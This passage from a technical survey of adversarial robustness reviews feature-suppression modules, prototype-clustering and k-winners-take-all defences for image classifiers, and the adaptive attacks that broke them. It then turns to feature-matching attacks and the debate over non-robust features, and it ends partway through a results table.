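While the module predicts "dog", the final margin is $f_1 + f_2$. An attacker who follows the gradient of the final loss lowers both features, which shrinks the margin from 5.0 to 3.8 but leaves the module's scores unchanged, and taking more steps doesn't help. The attack on the module lowers one feature and raises the other, so the module predicts the wrong class, which makes the final layer wrong too.

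The misleading gradient can even correct an error. Suppose a second dog has features (2.0, 2.1), which the module and the network both classify as a cat. The attacker tries to maximise the loss for "dog". With the cat weights in place, the gradient points towards raising both features. If the allowed pixel changes can raise the first feature by 0.6 but the second by only 0.4, the features become (2.6, 2.5). The module then switches to "dog", and the network classifies the attacked image correctly.

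This would also explain why attacking the second module alone failed. The second module takes as input features that the first has already multiplied, so it also receives the first module's hint.

*Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks Using Element-Wise Activation Scaling* (2022) shows the same pattern with larger numbers. Its module scales each activation by its own multiplier, again taken from the weights of the class that an extra classifier predicts. In the main result, a ResNet-18 with the module has 84.73% clean accuracy and 82.35% accuracy under C&W, compared with 44.70% under C&W without the module. That attack weighted the extra classifier's loss at 0.01, the same as in training. An appendix reports results for other weights. With a weight of zero, accuracy under FGSM was 86.09%, again above the clean level. With a weight of 10, accuracy under C&W was 46.79%, which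 cuts the module's gain from about 38 points to about two.

### Choosing channels by their relevance

Yan and colleagues also objected that the work on CAS had never shown that the suppressed channels were the harmful ones. Their replacement, channel-wise importance-based feature selection (CIFS), first measures how each channel affects the prediction. They define a channel's relevance to a class as the gradient of that class's logit with respect to the channel's activation, which equals the Grad-CAM channel weight up to a constant factor. A channel with negative relevance lowers the class's score when it becomes active.

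Sorting the 512 channels by relevance instead of frequency made the earlier findings easier to interpret. In a normally trained network, clean images mostly activate channels with positive relevance to their class, and attacked images activate more of the negative ones. Adversarial training corrects much of this, but around 150 negative channels remain too active under attack. Robustness also differs between classes. Under 20 steps of PGD, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 classified 69.0% of automobiles correctly and 16.7% of cats. The most active channels were also the most relevant for automobiles, but not for cats.

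CIFS works in three steps:

1. A small "probe" network reads the features at some layer and makes a provisional prediction.
2. The module computes how much each channel contributes to the sum of the probe's two highest logits.
3. It turns these relevances $g_i$ into multipliers and applies them to the channels.

The best version uses a softmax for the third step:

$$m_i = \frac{\exp(g_i)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j)}$$

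Three channels with relevances of 2, 0 and −2 would get multipliers of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so very little of the third channel's activity would reach the next layer.

The module uses two logits because the probe's top-ranked class is often wrong under attack. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18 under 20-step PGD, the true class had the highest logit for 46.62% of images and one of the two highest for 71.71%. When the module used only the top logit, attacking the probe alone reduced accuracy to 47.24%, the same as attacking the whole system. With two logits, attacking the probe left the final accuracy at 54.96%, and the best combined attack reduced it to 51.23%.

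In the table of attacks above, CIFS's accuracy stays between 48.70% and 52.82% whatever the attacker targets. This is well below its clean accuracy of 83.86%, so CIFS does not show the kind of masking that affected CAS.

### Last epoch and best epoch

At the end of training, CIFS had 48.70% accuracy under 100-step PGD and 46.20% under AutoAttack, 4 and 2.2 points above the plain network. Much of that advantage depends on when training stops. Adversarially trained networks tend to overfit, so at some point their accuracy on attacked test images starts to fall while the training loss keeps improving. The plain ResNet-18 reached its best robust accuracy around epoch 75 of 120. Yan and colleagues report results for both the best epoch and the end of training, and the table gives accuracy under 100-step PGD.

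| Network | Last epoch | Best epoch |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no module | 44.72 | 49.47 |
| ResNet-18, CAS | 43.22 | 45.69 |
| ResNet-18, CIFS | 48.70 | 49.76 |
| WideResNet-28-10, no module | 47.08 | 54.17 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFS | 51.51 | 52.03 |

When each model is taken at its best epoch, the gain from CIFS falls to 0.3 points on the ResNet-18 and becomes a loss of 2.1 points on the larger WideResNet. Yan and colleagues suggest that suppressing channels reduces the larger network's capacity. They prefer to compare models at the last epoch, arguing that overtrained models are prone to overfitting. A method that prevents overfitting has some value, but CIFS offers little or no advantage over simply saving copies of the network during training and keeping the best one, ideally chosen on images outside the test set.

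The benefit also depends on the training method. With TRADES, the plain ResNet-18 had 48.83% accuracy at the last epoch and the CIFS version 43.65%. This five-point loss is hard to reconcile with the idea that suppressing channels of negative relevance makes networks robust in general. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet say explicitly why adjusting the channels helps.

### Do suppressed activations still carry class information?

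CAS and CIFS both assume that a network doesn't need the channels they suppress. In *FACM*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) instead tried to use information that survives an attack. They argued that intermediate layers often still indicate the true class, because the attack only had to change the last layer's output, and they trained extra classifiers on those layers to correct the network. Their proof shows only that this can happen. An attacker can also include the extra classifiers in the attack's loss, as Yan and colleagues did with CAS.

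Kim, Cho and colleagues, in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), tested the assumption more directly. Their module, FSR, splits a feature map $f$ into two parts:

$$f^+ = m \otimes f, \qquad f^- = (1-m) \otimes f$$

A small network learns to produce the mask $m$, which has a value between 0 and 1 for every location in every channel. Training pushes an auxiliary classifier to predict the true class from $f^+$ and the most likely wrong class from $f^-$. So $f^+$ should hold the activations that support the right answer under attack, and $f^-$ the ones that cause the mistake. Another small network then adjusts $f^-$ so that the auxiliary classifier can predict the true class from it too. The module adds the recalibrated $f^-$ to $f^+$ and passes on the sum.

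Kim and colleagues passed each part separately through the rest of the network to see what it contained. They also classified each part by a vote among its five nearest neighbours in the features of clean images. The table shows accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Features | AutoAttack | Five nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Robust part, $f^+$ | 45.82 | 66.21 |
| Non-robust part, $f^-$ | 28.39 | 54.69 |
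| Non-robust part after recalibration | 44.52 | 66.34 |
| Complete output | 46.41 | 70.91 |

With ten classes, guessing gives 10%. The non-robust part does much better on both measures, even though the training pushed it towards a wrong class. This is good evidence that the activations a suppression method would discard still carry class information, though how much is less certain. The later layers never learned to classify from $f^-$ alone, which would lower its score. But the module computes the mask from the whole feature map, so the pattern of gaps in $f^-$ may reveal something about the activations removed from it.

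Features can carry class information without adding much to robustness. Under AutoAttack, the complete output beats the robust part alone by only 0.59 points. Kim and colleagues also retrained the network with parts of the module missing. Plain adversarial training gave 44.11%, separation alone 44.96%, recalibration of the whole map 45.47%, and the full module 46.41%. Recalibration without separation therefore gives more than half of the 2.3-point gain. FSR adds 1.26 million parameters to a network of 11.17 million, and a control like the "null" block of Xie and colleagues would show how much the extra layers contribute alone. Clean accuracy fell from 85.02% to 81.46%. Kim and colleagues attribute such drops to the module's search for malicious activations in images that have none.

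The same paper tested Xie and colleagues' feature denoising in this setting. With denoising, the model had 44.57% accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.46 percentage points higher than with adversarial training alone.

### Later tests and successors

Four groups have run AutoAttack on adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks with these modules on CIFAR-10. Bai et al. and Yan et al. report figures from the last training epoch.

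| Tested by | No module | CAS | CIFS | FSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 41.90 | 44.74 | – | – |
| Yan and colleagues | 44.00 | 42.70 | 46.20 | – |
| Kim and colleagues | 44.11 | 44.23 | 43.94 | 46.41 |
| *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* | 44.28 | 43.40 | 43.65 | 45.92 |

Each module gained between two and three points in its designers' own test. In the other tests, CAS and CIFS had almost no effect or a negative one, while FSR still gained 1.6 points. A fifth result for CAS, 65.31% in the paper on element-wise scaling, is more than 20 points higher than any in the table. That test used only two of AutoAttack's components and may have aimed them only at the final output.

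The most recent of these comparisons, from June 2026, covers two networks, three datasets and three training methods. In all 18 combinations, AutoAttack accuracy was lower with CAS or CIFS than with no module. FSR beat the plain network in 14 of them. FTA2C, a 2026 successor to FSR that puts more emphasis on aligning the features of clean and attacked images, beat it in 11. It also nearly doubles the size of a ResNet-18. Recalibration is also used on other kinds of data. *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applies it to classifiers that combine several views of the same object, on the assumption that some attacked features can return to their clean state.

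The 2026 comparison comes from the designers of a competing module, A3, which did better than the plain network in all 18 cases. A3 learns a mask over channels and uses it to scale activations down. During training, it also scales them up to produce deliberately worse features that the network learns to avoid. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, A3 raised accuracy under 100-step PGD from 47.51% to 57.01%, but under AutoAttack only from 44.28% to 47.28%.

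*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* reports a test that helps to explain the difference. Switching off the scaling in a trained network lowered accuracy under PGD by eight points, to 48.87%, and accuracy under AutoAttack by about half a point, to 46.72%. Most of the gain that remains under AutoAttack therefore comes from how A3 changes the training, while the scaling itself mainly raises accuracy under PGD.

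The A3 paper includes histograms of activation magnitude for clean and attacked images, which overlap in the network without A3 but separate when A3 is added. The designers consider this separation a benefit because the module can then pick out the activations that the attack caused. The 2022 paper on element-wise scaling had also found a larger difference between clean and attacked activations in its own network, and proposed this as a new direction for defences. Bai and colleagues, however, had treated a smaller difference in how often channels activate as the sign of a robust network. By that standard, the histograms would favour the network without A3, which is three points less accurate under AutoAttack.

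## Clustered and sparse features: prototype conformity and k-winners-take-all

Two other defences from 2019 changed how a layer's features are arranged, whereas the suppression modules dealt with channels one at a time. Prototype conformity gathers the features of each class into a tight cluster, far from the other clusters. k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) switches off all but the largest activations in each layer. With adversarial training added, their reported accuracies on attacked CIFAR-10 images were about 47% and 51% respectively, but stronger attacks later reduced both to near zero. An argument given for prototype conformity was that a wide gap between clusters guarantees robustness, which is true only if the gap is large compared with how far an attacker can move the features.

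### Pulling each class towards a centre

In *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2019), the starting point is that small perturbations change predictions because the features of different classes lie close together. The remedy is an extra training loss:

$$L_{PC} = \sum_i \left\{ \|f_i - w_{y_i}\| - \frac{1}{C-1} \sum_{j \neq y_i} \left( \|f_i - w_j\| + \|w_{y_i} - w_j\| \right) \right\}$$

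Here $f_i$ is the feature vector of image $i$, $y_i$ is its class, $w_j$ is the centre (or prototype) of class $j$, and $C$ is the number of classes. The first term pulls the image's features towards the centre of its class. The other two push the features away from the other centres and the centres away from each other. The network learns the centres during training. Mustafa and colleagues trained a ResNet-110 normally for 200 epochs, then for another 300 with this loss added at three depths.

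The table shows their CIFAR-10 results in percent, with a budget of 0.03 (just under 8/255) and ten PGD steps.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.80 | 21.4 | 0.01 |
| Prototype conformity | 90.45 | 67.7 | 27.2 |
| The same, with adversarial training | 91.89 | 74.9 | 46.7 |

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy by several points, so the small rise in the last row is odd. It may mean that the attacks used in training were weak.

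Mustafa and colleagues also plotted penultimate-layer features in two dimensions. PGD moves an image's features out of its class's cluster in the normally trained network, but not in theirs. However, without adversarial training, PGD reduced the number of images their network classified correctly by more than two thirds, so the plot shows the less common outcome. Like a t-SNE plot, it also doesn't show the effect of perturbations that this PGD run didn't find.

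An ablation looked more convincing, with accuracy under PGD rising from 13.56% when the prototype loss was applied at the last of the three depths to 20.70% at the last two and 27.23% at all three. The defence also passed three checks for gradient masking: PGD lowered accuracy more than FGSM, white-box attacks lowered it more than black-box ones, and accuracy fell steadily as the allowed perturbation grew. In an adaptive test, PGD maximised the prototype loss together with the usual one, and accuracy hardly changed, at 27.09%.

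### Stronger attacks on prototype conformity

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the publicly released network, and its accuracy fell to 0.28%. They list the reported accuracy as 32.32%, which matches neither PGD figure in the table above, but 0.28% is far below all three figures. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 44.04% accuracy in the same evaluation.

Much of the drop came from the search alone. Croce and Hein also ran ordinary PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss, using 100 steps and five restarts:

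| Step size, as a multiple of the budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17.04% |
| 0.25 | 13.79% |
| 2 | 4.39% |

With a budget of 8 levels, a step of 16 takes a colour value to one end of its permitted range wherever it started. PGD then jumps between extreme perturbations instead of increasing the loss gradually. Croce and Hein call this an informed random search, and suspect that the defences on which it works best have loss surfaces that lead smaller steps in the wrong direction. Mustafa and colleagues had used steps of a tenth of the budget. Their adaptive test changed the loss but apparently not the search method, which helps explain why it found nothing new.

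Pang and colleagues proposed a similar defence, which trains features to lie near fixed class centres and predicts the class with the nearest centre. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it with PGD on the cross-entropy loss, which left 24% accuracy. The logits were abnormal, with the largest near 0 and the rest near −200, but dividing them by a constant only lowered accuracy to 18%. They then dropped the cross-entropy loss and minimised the distance from the image's features to each wrong centre in turn, which lowered accuracy to below 0.5%. The training had separated the clusters on clean images, but the attack could still move an image's features from one cluster to another.

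Croce and Hein tested this defence with and without adversarial training. The network kept 43.48% accuracy under attack with adversarial training and 0.00% without it. This suggests that the robustness came from adversarial training and not from the centres.

### The gap between clusters and the reach of the attacker

Mustafa and colleagues give a condition for guaranteed robustness. If permitted perturbations can move an image's features by at most $\lambda$, and the two closest samples from different classes are more than $2\lambda$ apart, then the regions an attacker can reach from them don't overlap, and a boundary can pass between them. The reasoning is correct, but the training loss controls only the gap and does not limit $\lambda$.

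A Lipschitz constant does limit it. This is a number $K$ such that, for any two images,

$$\|f(x') - f(x)\|_2 \le K \, \|x' - x\|_\infty$$

where $f(x)$ is the feature vector. An attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can therefore move the features by at most $K\epsilon$. Suppose the network predicts the class of the nearest centre, and an image's features lie at distance $a$ from the right centre and $b$ from the nearest wrong one. If the features move by $s$, the first distance grows to at most $a + s$ and the second shrinks to no less than $b - s$. The prediction can't change as long as $s < (b - a)/2$.

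The next table applies this to three imaginary networks with two classes each. Colour values run from 0 to 1, and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.031.

| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between centres | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Image to right centre, $a$ | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Image to wrong centre, $b$ | 9 | 90 | 90 |
| Movement tolerated, $(b-a)/2$ | 4 | 40 | 40 |
| Lipschitz constant, $K$ | 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
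| Largest possible movement, $K\epsilon$ | 3.1 | 31.4 | 62.7 |
| Prediction guaranteed? | yes | yes | no |

Network B is network A with every feature multiplied by ten. Its clusters are ten times as far apart, but it is exactly as robust. Its prototype loss is much lower, since the image contributes 1 − (9 + 10) = −18 in network A and −180 in network B. Once the clusters are well separated, a network can keep lowering this loss just by enlarging its features.

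Networks B and C would look the same in a plot of clean features, yet only B has a guarantee. Comparing pairs of clean images doesn't reveal the difference either. Two photographs of dogs might differ by 0.8 in some colour value and by only 5 in their features, a ratio of about 6, but the ratio could still be 2,000 in some other direction, which is the one an attacker looks for. A weak attack also gives only a lower bound on $K$. If it moves the features of network C by 25, $K$ is at least about 800 but could be much larger.

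The argument from separation holds for an image when someone has proved an upper limit on how far any permitted perturbation can move its features, and that limit is below the movement tolerated for that image. The distances must also decide the prediction. If a separate linear layer decides it, the layer's boundary may cut through a cluster even when the clusters are far apart. The guarantee covers only images whose distances someone has checked, so a wide average gap on the training set proves nothing about an unusual test image.

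The usual difficulty is getting a small enough limit. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid limit, but 20 layers that each stretch distances by a factor of at most 1.5 give a product of about 3,300, and the real network may stretch distances far less. A failure to prove robustness therefore doesn't show that an attack exists. Croce and colleagues note that certified methods often underestimate robustness considerably, especially for networks whose training didn't include the certification.

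### Keeping only the largest activations

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, changed only the activation function. Most networks use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. k-WTA instead looks at a whole layer's output $v$, across all channels and locations, and applies

$$\phi_k(v)_j = \begin{cases} v_j & \text{if } v_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

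The number $k$ is a fixed share of the layer's size, usually 10% or 20%.

For example, take a layer with four units and $k = 2$, followed by a unit that computes the first activation plus the second minus the third.

| | Layer's output | Next unit with ReLU | Next unit with k-WTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.00, 2.10, 2.00, 0.50 | 3.10 | 5.10 |
| Slightly altered | 3.00, 2.04, 2.06, 0.50 | 2.98 | 0.94 |

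With ReLU, the next unit changes by 0.12. With k-WTA, the third unit replaces the second among the winners, and the next unit falls by 4.16. The gradient at the clean image predicts a fall of 0.06, because the third unit has no effect there.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the defence to these jumps. They prove that in a wide layer with random weights, a small change in the input will almost certainly change the set of winners. Jumps therefore lie close to every image, and the gradient is undefined at each jump. Training still works because the weights have far more dimensions than the input, and a small change in the weights seldom alters the winners. Plots of the loss around an image show a jagged surface for k-WTA and a smooth one for ReLU. Their stated aim was a network whose adversarial examples are "evasive rather than eliminated". They knew that attacks using smooth approximations had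 broken earlier defences of this kind, but argued that with k-WTA the errors of any approximation would accumulate from layer to layer.

In their tests, replacing ReLU with k-WTA in an adversarially trained ResNet-18 raised its worst accuracy across several attacks on CIFAR-10 from 43.6% to 50.7%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 83.5% to 78.9%. Without adversarial training, k-WTA raised accuracy under attack from 0.0% to 13.1%.

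k-WTA is the worst case for the Lipschitz argument. Its features jump, so an arbitrarily small change of input can move them by a fixed amount, and no finite $K$ exists. The theorem that Xiao and colleagues offer in support of the defence shows that such jumps are everywhere, which rules out a Lipschitz guarantee. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the jumps might even create adversarial examples where an ordinary network would be confidently right.

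### Looking past the jumps

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. Around individual images, they saw the loss stay roughly constant and then jump to a new level, even for perturbations far below the budget. The gradient at a point describes only the flat stretch around it, so it doesn't show how the loss changes over larger distances.

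Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random perturbations about as large as the budget. This largely cancels the jumps and leaves the overall trend. After 100 steps in the averaged direction, accuracy was 0% for the normally trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Adding k-WTA had therefore made adversarial training much worse. They found the same problem in many combined defences, because a network never learns to resist adversarial examples if the attack used in training can't find them reliably.

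Other researchers found the same weakness, to varying degrees.

| Tested by | Network | Reported or under plain PGD | Under a stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 50.0% | 0.16% (averaged gradient) |
| Bai and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 50.72% | 16.72% (averaged gradient) |
| Croce and Hein | DenseNet-121 | 52.4% | 18.50% (AutoAttack) |
| Croce and colleagues | DenseNet-121 | – | 7.40% (Square Attack, 30 restarts) |

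Bai and colleagues kept twice as many winners per layer as Tramèr and colleagues, which may partly explain why their figure was higher. In Croce and Hein's test, the gradient-free Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%, further than the two PGD variants, which left it at 39.99% and 32.34%. A gradient-free attack outperforming gradient-based ones is a symptom of gradient masking.

Xiao and colleagues had looked for this symptom but didn't find it, because their black-box attacks were all transfer attacks. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that they never considered an attacker who queries the defended network. Tramèr and colleagues add that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so such attacks can't refute a claim of 50% accuracy.

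### Lessons from thirteen defences

k-WTA and Pang and colleagues' centres were two of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. The designers of twelve replied and confirmed the results. No new techniques were needed; the designers had mostly reused attacks that had broken some earlier defence, without asking how their own might fail.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. Surviving a known attack is therefore only a sanity check, even if that attack was originally adaptive. Bai and colleagues' module, for example, kept 53.20% accuracy under the averaged-gradient attack that had broken k-WTA, but gave no benefit when Yan and colleagues attacked the module's prediction.

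Tramèr and colleagues recommend that designers base their evaluation on attacks made for the specific defence and move the rest to an appendix. The attack should stay as close as possible to plain gradient descent on the whole system, because each added component can introduce errors. A higher value of its loss should always mean a stronger attack. Athalye and colleagues add that the attacker should move last, after the designers have fixed every detail, and that papers should count an image as robust only if it survives every attack tried. k-WTA's accuracy falls under that rule from 20.44% against the best single attack in AutoAttack to 18.50% against all four.

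*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the same pattern, a persistent cycle in which adaptive attacks break each new defence, and lists the drawbacks of the methods that survive. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, doesn't carry over to other kinds of perturbation and scales poorly with model size, though Wang and colleagues' billion-parameter transformer is an exception to the last point if we ignore the computing power it needs. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input, gives provable guarantees, but typically only for perturbations too small for people to notice.

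## Attacks that produce the features of a different image

Tramèr and colleagues broke one clustering defence by moving an image's features to the centre of a wrong class. An attacker can also copy the features of a specific image. In 2016, researchers showed that an almost invisible change could give a picture of a car nearly the same hidden features as a picture of a dog. Such features look orderly but match the wrong picture, so an attack can succeed without leaving noise in the feature maps. Later experiments suggest that even the noise from ordinary attacks is partly a response to real patterns in the data that people can't see.

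### Matching a guide image

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, start with a source image $I_s$ and an unrelated guide image $I_g$. They search for an image that stays close to the source but has the guide's features at a chosen layer $k$:

$$I_\alpha = \arg\min_I \|\phi_k(I) - \phi_k(I_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|I - I_s\|_\infty < \delta$$

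Here $\phi_k(I)$ is the feature vector of image $I$ at layer $k$, and $\delta$ is the perturbation budget, usually 10/255. Most of the tests used Caffenet, an early ImageNet network whose penultimate layer has 4,096 values.

Similar attacks existed for older, hand-designed features such as SIFT. According to *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015), Tatu and colleagues had given arbitrary pairs of images nearly identical SIFT features. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) describes an iterative attack that accepts any feature vector as its target, so the attacker doesn't need a real guide image.

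The formula contains no class labels, but the attack still controls the prediction. Sabour and colleagues matched penultimate-layer features for 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs. Caffenet never predicted the source's class, and it predicted the guide's class 95% of the time. For other networks, some of which classify scenes instead of objects, the figure was between 97% and 100%. On average, 54% of the images made for one network also fooled the others, but the other networks usually didn't predict the guide's class. The match is therefore mostly specific to the attacked network.

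The next table shows how close the attacked image's features came to the guide's. Each number is the feature distance from the attacked image to the guide, divided by the feature distance from the source to the guide, so 1 means the attack brought the features no closer and 0 means they match exactly.

| Budget | Second convolutional layer | Penultimate layer | Penultimate layer, random weights |
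|---|---|---|---|
| 5/255 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 10/255 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 25/255 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Matching is much easier in late layers because small changes have had more layers to grow through. The last column comes from an untrained network with random weights. When the random weights were orthogonal instead, the penultimate-layer ratios were within 0.02 of the trained network's. A network can therefore be vulnerable to this attack without any training, and Sabour and colleagues suggest that the architecture may be part of the cause.

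On low-resolution images and handwritten digits, Sabour and colleagues sometimes had to raise the budget until traces of the guide became visible. This limitation matters because many feature-level defences were tested on CIFAR-10, whose images are tiny. Sabour and colleagues also did not attack any adversarially trained networks.

### Whether the matched features look typical

An adversarial image's features can be close to the guide's and still be odd in a way that reveals the attack. Sabour and colleagues used three tests to look for such oddities.

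The first test compared the nearest neighbours of the attacked image and the guide. In Caffenet's penultimate layer, the two had the same three nearest neighbours in 71% of cases and shared at least two in 95%. In GoogLeNet, a deeper network, the figures were 87% and 100%.

The second test fitted a Gaussian distribution, centred on the guide, to 15 of the guide's 20 nearest neighbours. It then compared the likelihood of the attacked image's features under this distribution with the likelihoods of the guide's other close neighbours and of more distant ones. The third test compared the directions from each point to the same 15 neighbours. In both tests, the attacked image's features looked like those of an ordinary photograph near the guide in feature space.

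The second and third tests are not fully independent, because a point very close to the guide will score well on any measure centred on the guide. A distance ratio of 0.12 therefore already makes a good result likely. A detector might still detect something unusual in the small remaining difference, and Sabour and colleagues leave that question open.

For a more informative comparison, they used an ordinary attack, making a second set of images by optimising only for a wrong label. The features of these images did look unusual, because they didn't fit a Gaussian around their nearest neighbour well. The images also kept more of the source's activity. In the penultimate layer, the units active for both the source and the attacked image made up 39% of the units active for either, compared with 12% for the feature-matching attack. Yet feature matching changed the share of active units by 7 percentage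 points, compared with 13 for the ordinary attack, so it had mostly replaced one set of active units with another of similar size.

### Meaningful features and faithful features

Features are meaningful if they form a pattern that the network normally produces for some real object, and faithful if they represent the object in the input image. Xie and colleagues' argument from feature maps depends on both properties, but a tidy map is evidence only that the features are meaningful.

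Suppose a layer has four channels. The "car" logit is the sum of the first two, and the "dog" logit is the sum of the other two.

| Image | Wheel | Window | Fur | Snout | Active channels | Change from clean car | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean car | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | – | car |
| Car, ordinary attack | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 114% | dog |
| Car, matched to a dog | 0 | 0 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 2 | 199% | dog |
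| Clean dog | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | – | dog |

The ordinary attack produces features that look noisy, with four active channels instead of two. The matched attack's features look as clean as a real photograph's, so someone who saw only those features would have no reason for suspicion. Measuring the change from the clean car's features, as Liao and colleagues do, reveals both attacks, and the change is larger for the matched attack.

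Someone who holds the noise reading can answer that researchers evaluating a defence have the clean image, so they can check whether the attacked image's features stayed near the clean ones. Most of Sabour and colleagues' images would fail this check. At a budget of 10/255, only 8% of them were closer to their source in feature space than two images of the source's class are to each other on average. But a system in use receives only the attacked image, so it has no clean features for comparison.

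The position of the activity can also reveal a mismatch. If an attack matches a convolutional layer, the "fur" map will be strong wherever the dog stood in the guide photograph, even if the source shows sky there. An attacker can reduce this problem by choosing a guide whose object is in the same place as the source's object. Penultimate-layer features usually have no positions to check.

The original pictures showed ordinary PGD attacks, which did leave noise, so the description of those attacks is still accurate. Adversarial training may also prevent an attack from matching a guide image's features, because in a robust network an image with those features tends to look like the guide. Even so, clean-looking feature maps don't show that a network is robust, since it can make an error with features that look normal.

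### Predictive patterns that people can't see

Xie and colleagues define feature noise as activations where the image contains nothing relevant. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) questions what counts as relevant. It argues that images contain patterns that people can't perceive but that predict the class well, and that attacks work by altering these patterns.

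They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted change:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

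A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

Suppose dog photographs contain a faint pattern that shifts each of 1,000 colour values by 0.01 in a fixed direction, and cat photographs contain the opposite pattern. Each value also varies at random by about 0.1, so nobody could see the pattern. But a unit that adds up all 1,000 values with the right signs gets +10 or −10 from the pattern and only about 3 from the random variation, so it tells dogs from cats more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can shift the unit's total by 31, which turns +10 into −21.

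The unit's response to the attacked image looks like noise to a person, but it is good evidence of a cat for the network, because the same response on clean images nearly always means a cat. If attacks work this way, a filter that removed the response would also remove information that helps the network classify clean images. Adding denoising blocks to a normally trained network hardly changed its accuracy on clean images, which suggests that the blocks left most such patterns in place or that the network learned other ways to use them.

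### Training on attacked images with wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Change each training image slightly with targeted PGD, so that the network assigns it to a chosen wrong class.
3. Relabel the image with that wrong class.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images and test it on clean images with their correct labels.

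To a person, every label in the new training set looks wrong. The researchers chose the wrong class either at random or by a fixed rule, such as labelling every cat as a deer. For CIFAR-10, the perturbation budget was 0.5 in the $\ell_2$ norm, or an average change of about 2 levels per colour value. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's animals into nine broad classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
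|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, wrong labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the stronger evidence. Under the fixed rule, a network that learned from visible content would call every clean cat a deer and score close to 0%. The new network scored 43.7% on clean photographs, so it must have learned a good deal from PGD's changes, which therefore can't have been meaningless.

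The same idea could explain why attacks transfer. If two networks learn the same hidden patterns, a change to those patterns fools both. Ilyas and colleagues tested five architectures and found that those which learned more from the relabelled images were also easier to fool with attacks made for the original network.

### Replies to the experiment

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several replies published in August 2019, Goh (2019) asked whether PGD had added faint traces of visible features. Goh trained a linear classifier on only ten provably robust features. With random wrong labels, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 10% for guessing, so some of the accuracy in that version of the experiment could come from robust features. With the fixed rule, it reached only 6.81%, so leakage doesn't explain the stronger result.

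In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh also found a flaw in the definition of these features. A robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one can be combined into one that counts as useful and non-robust, although the fragile part predicts nothing. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but point out that such mixtures couldn't produce their fixed-rule result, because the attack would flip only the useless part and the new network would learn to connect the useful part with the wrong class.

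Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result without any attack. Wallace trained a network briefly, used it to label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on those images and their wrong labels had 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace attributes this to the wrong labels passing on information about the first network. In a more extreme case, a network trained on pictures of clothes labelled by a digit classifier correctly classified 91% of handwritten digits.

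*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replies that the original experiment was meant to pass on the first network's features. A network that learned useless features this way would do badly on the test set. This is a fair answer for photographs, where a mistake often has a real cue behind it. For example, a network may call a horse a frog because the background is green. The clothes example is harder to explain this way, since it shows that images can carry information about a classifier without containing the objects it classifies.

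The reply most relevant to feature noise is *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019). Nakkiran looked for perturbations that fool one network $f$ but leave ten others, $f_1, \ldots, f_{10}$, correct, by minimising

$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

where $t$ is the target class and $y$ the true one. The results below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with wrong labels assigned by a fixed rule.

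| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the target on the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
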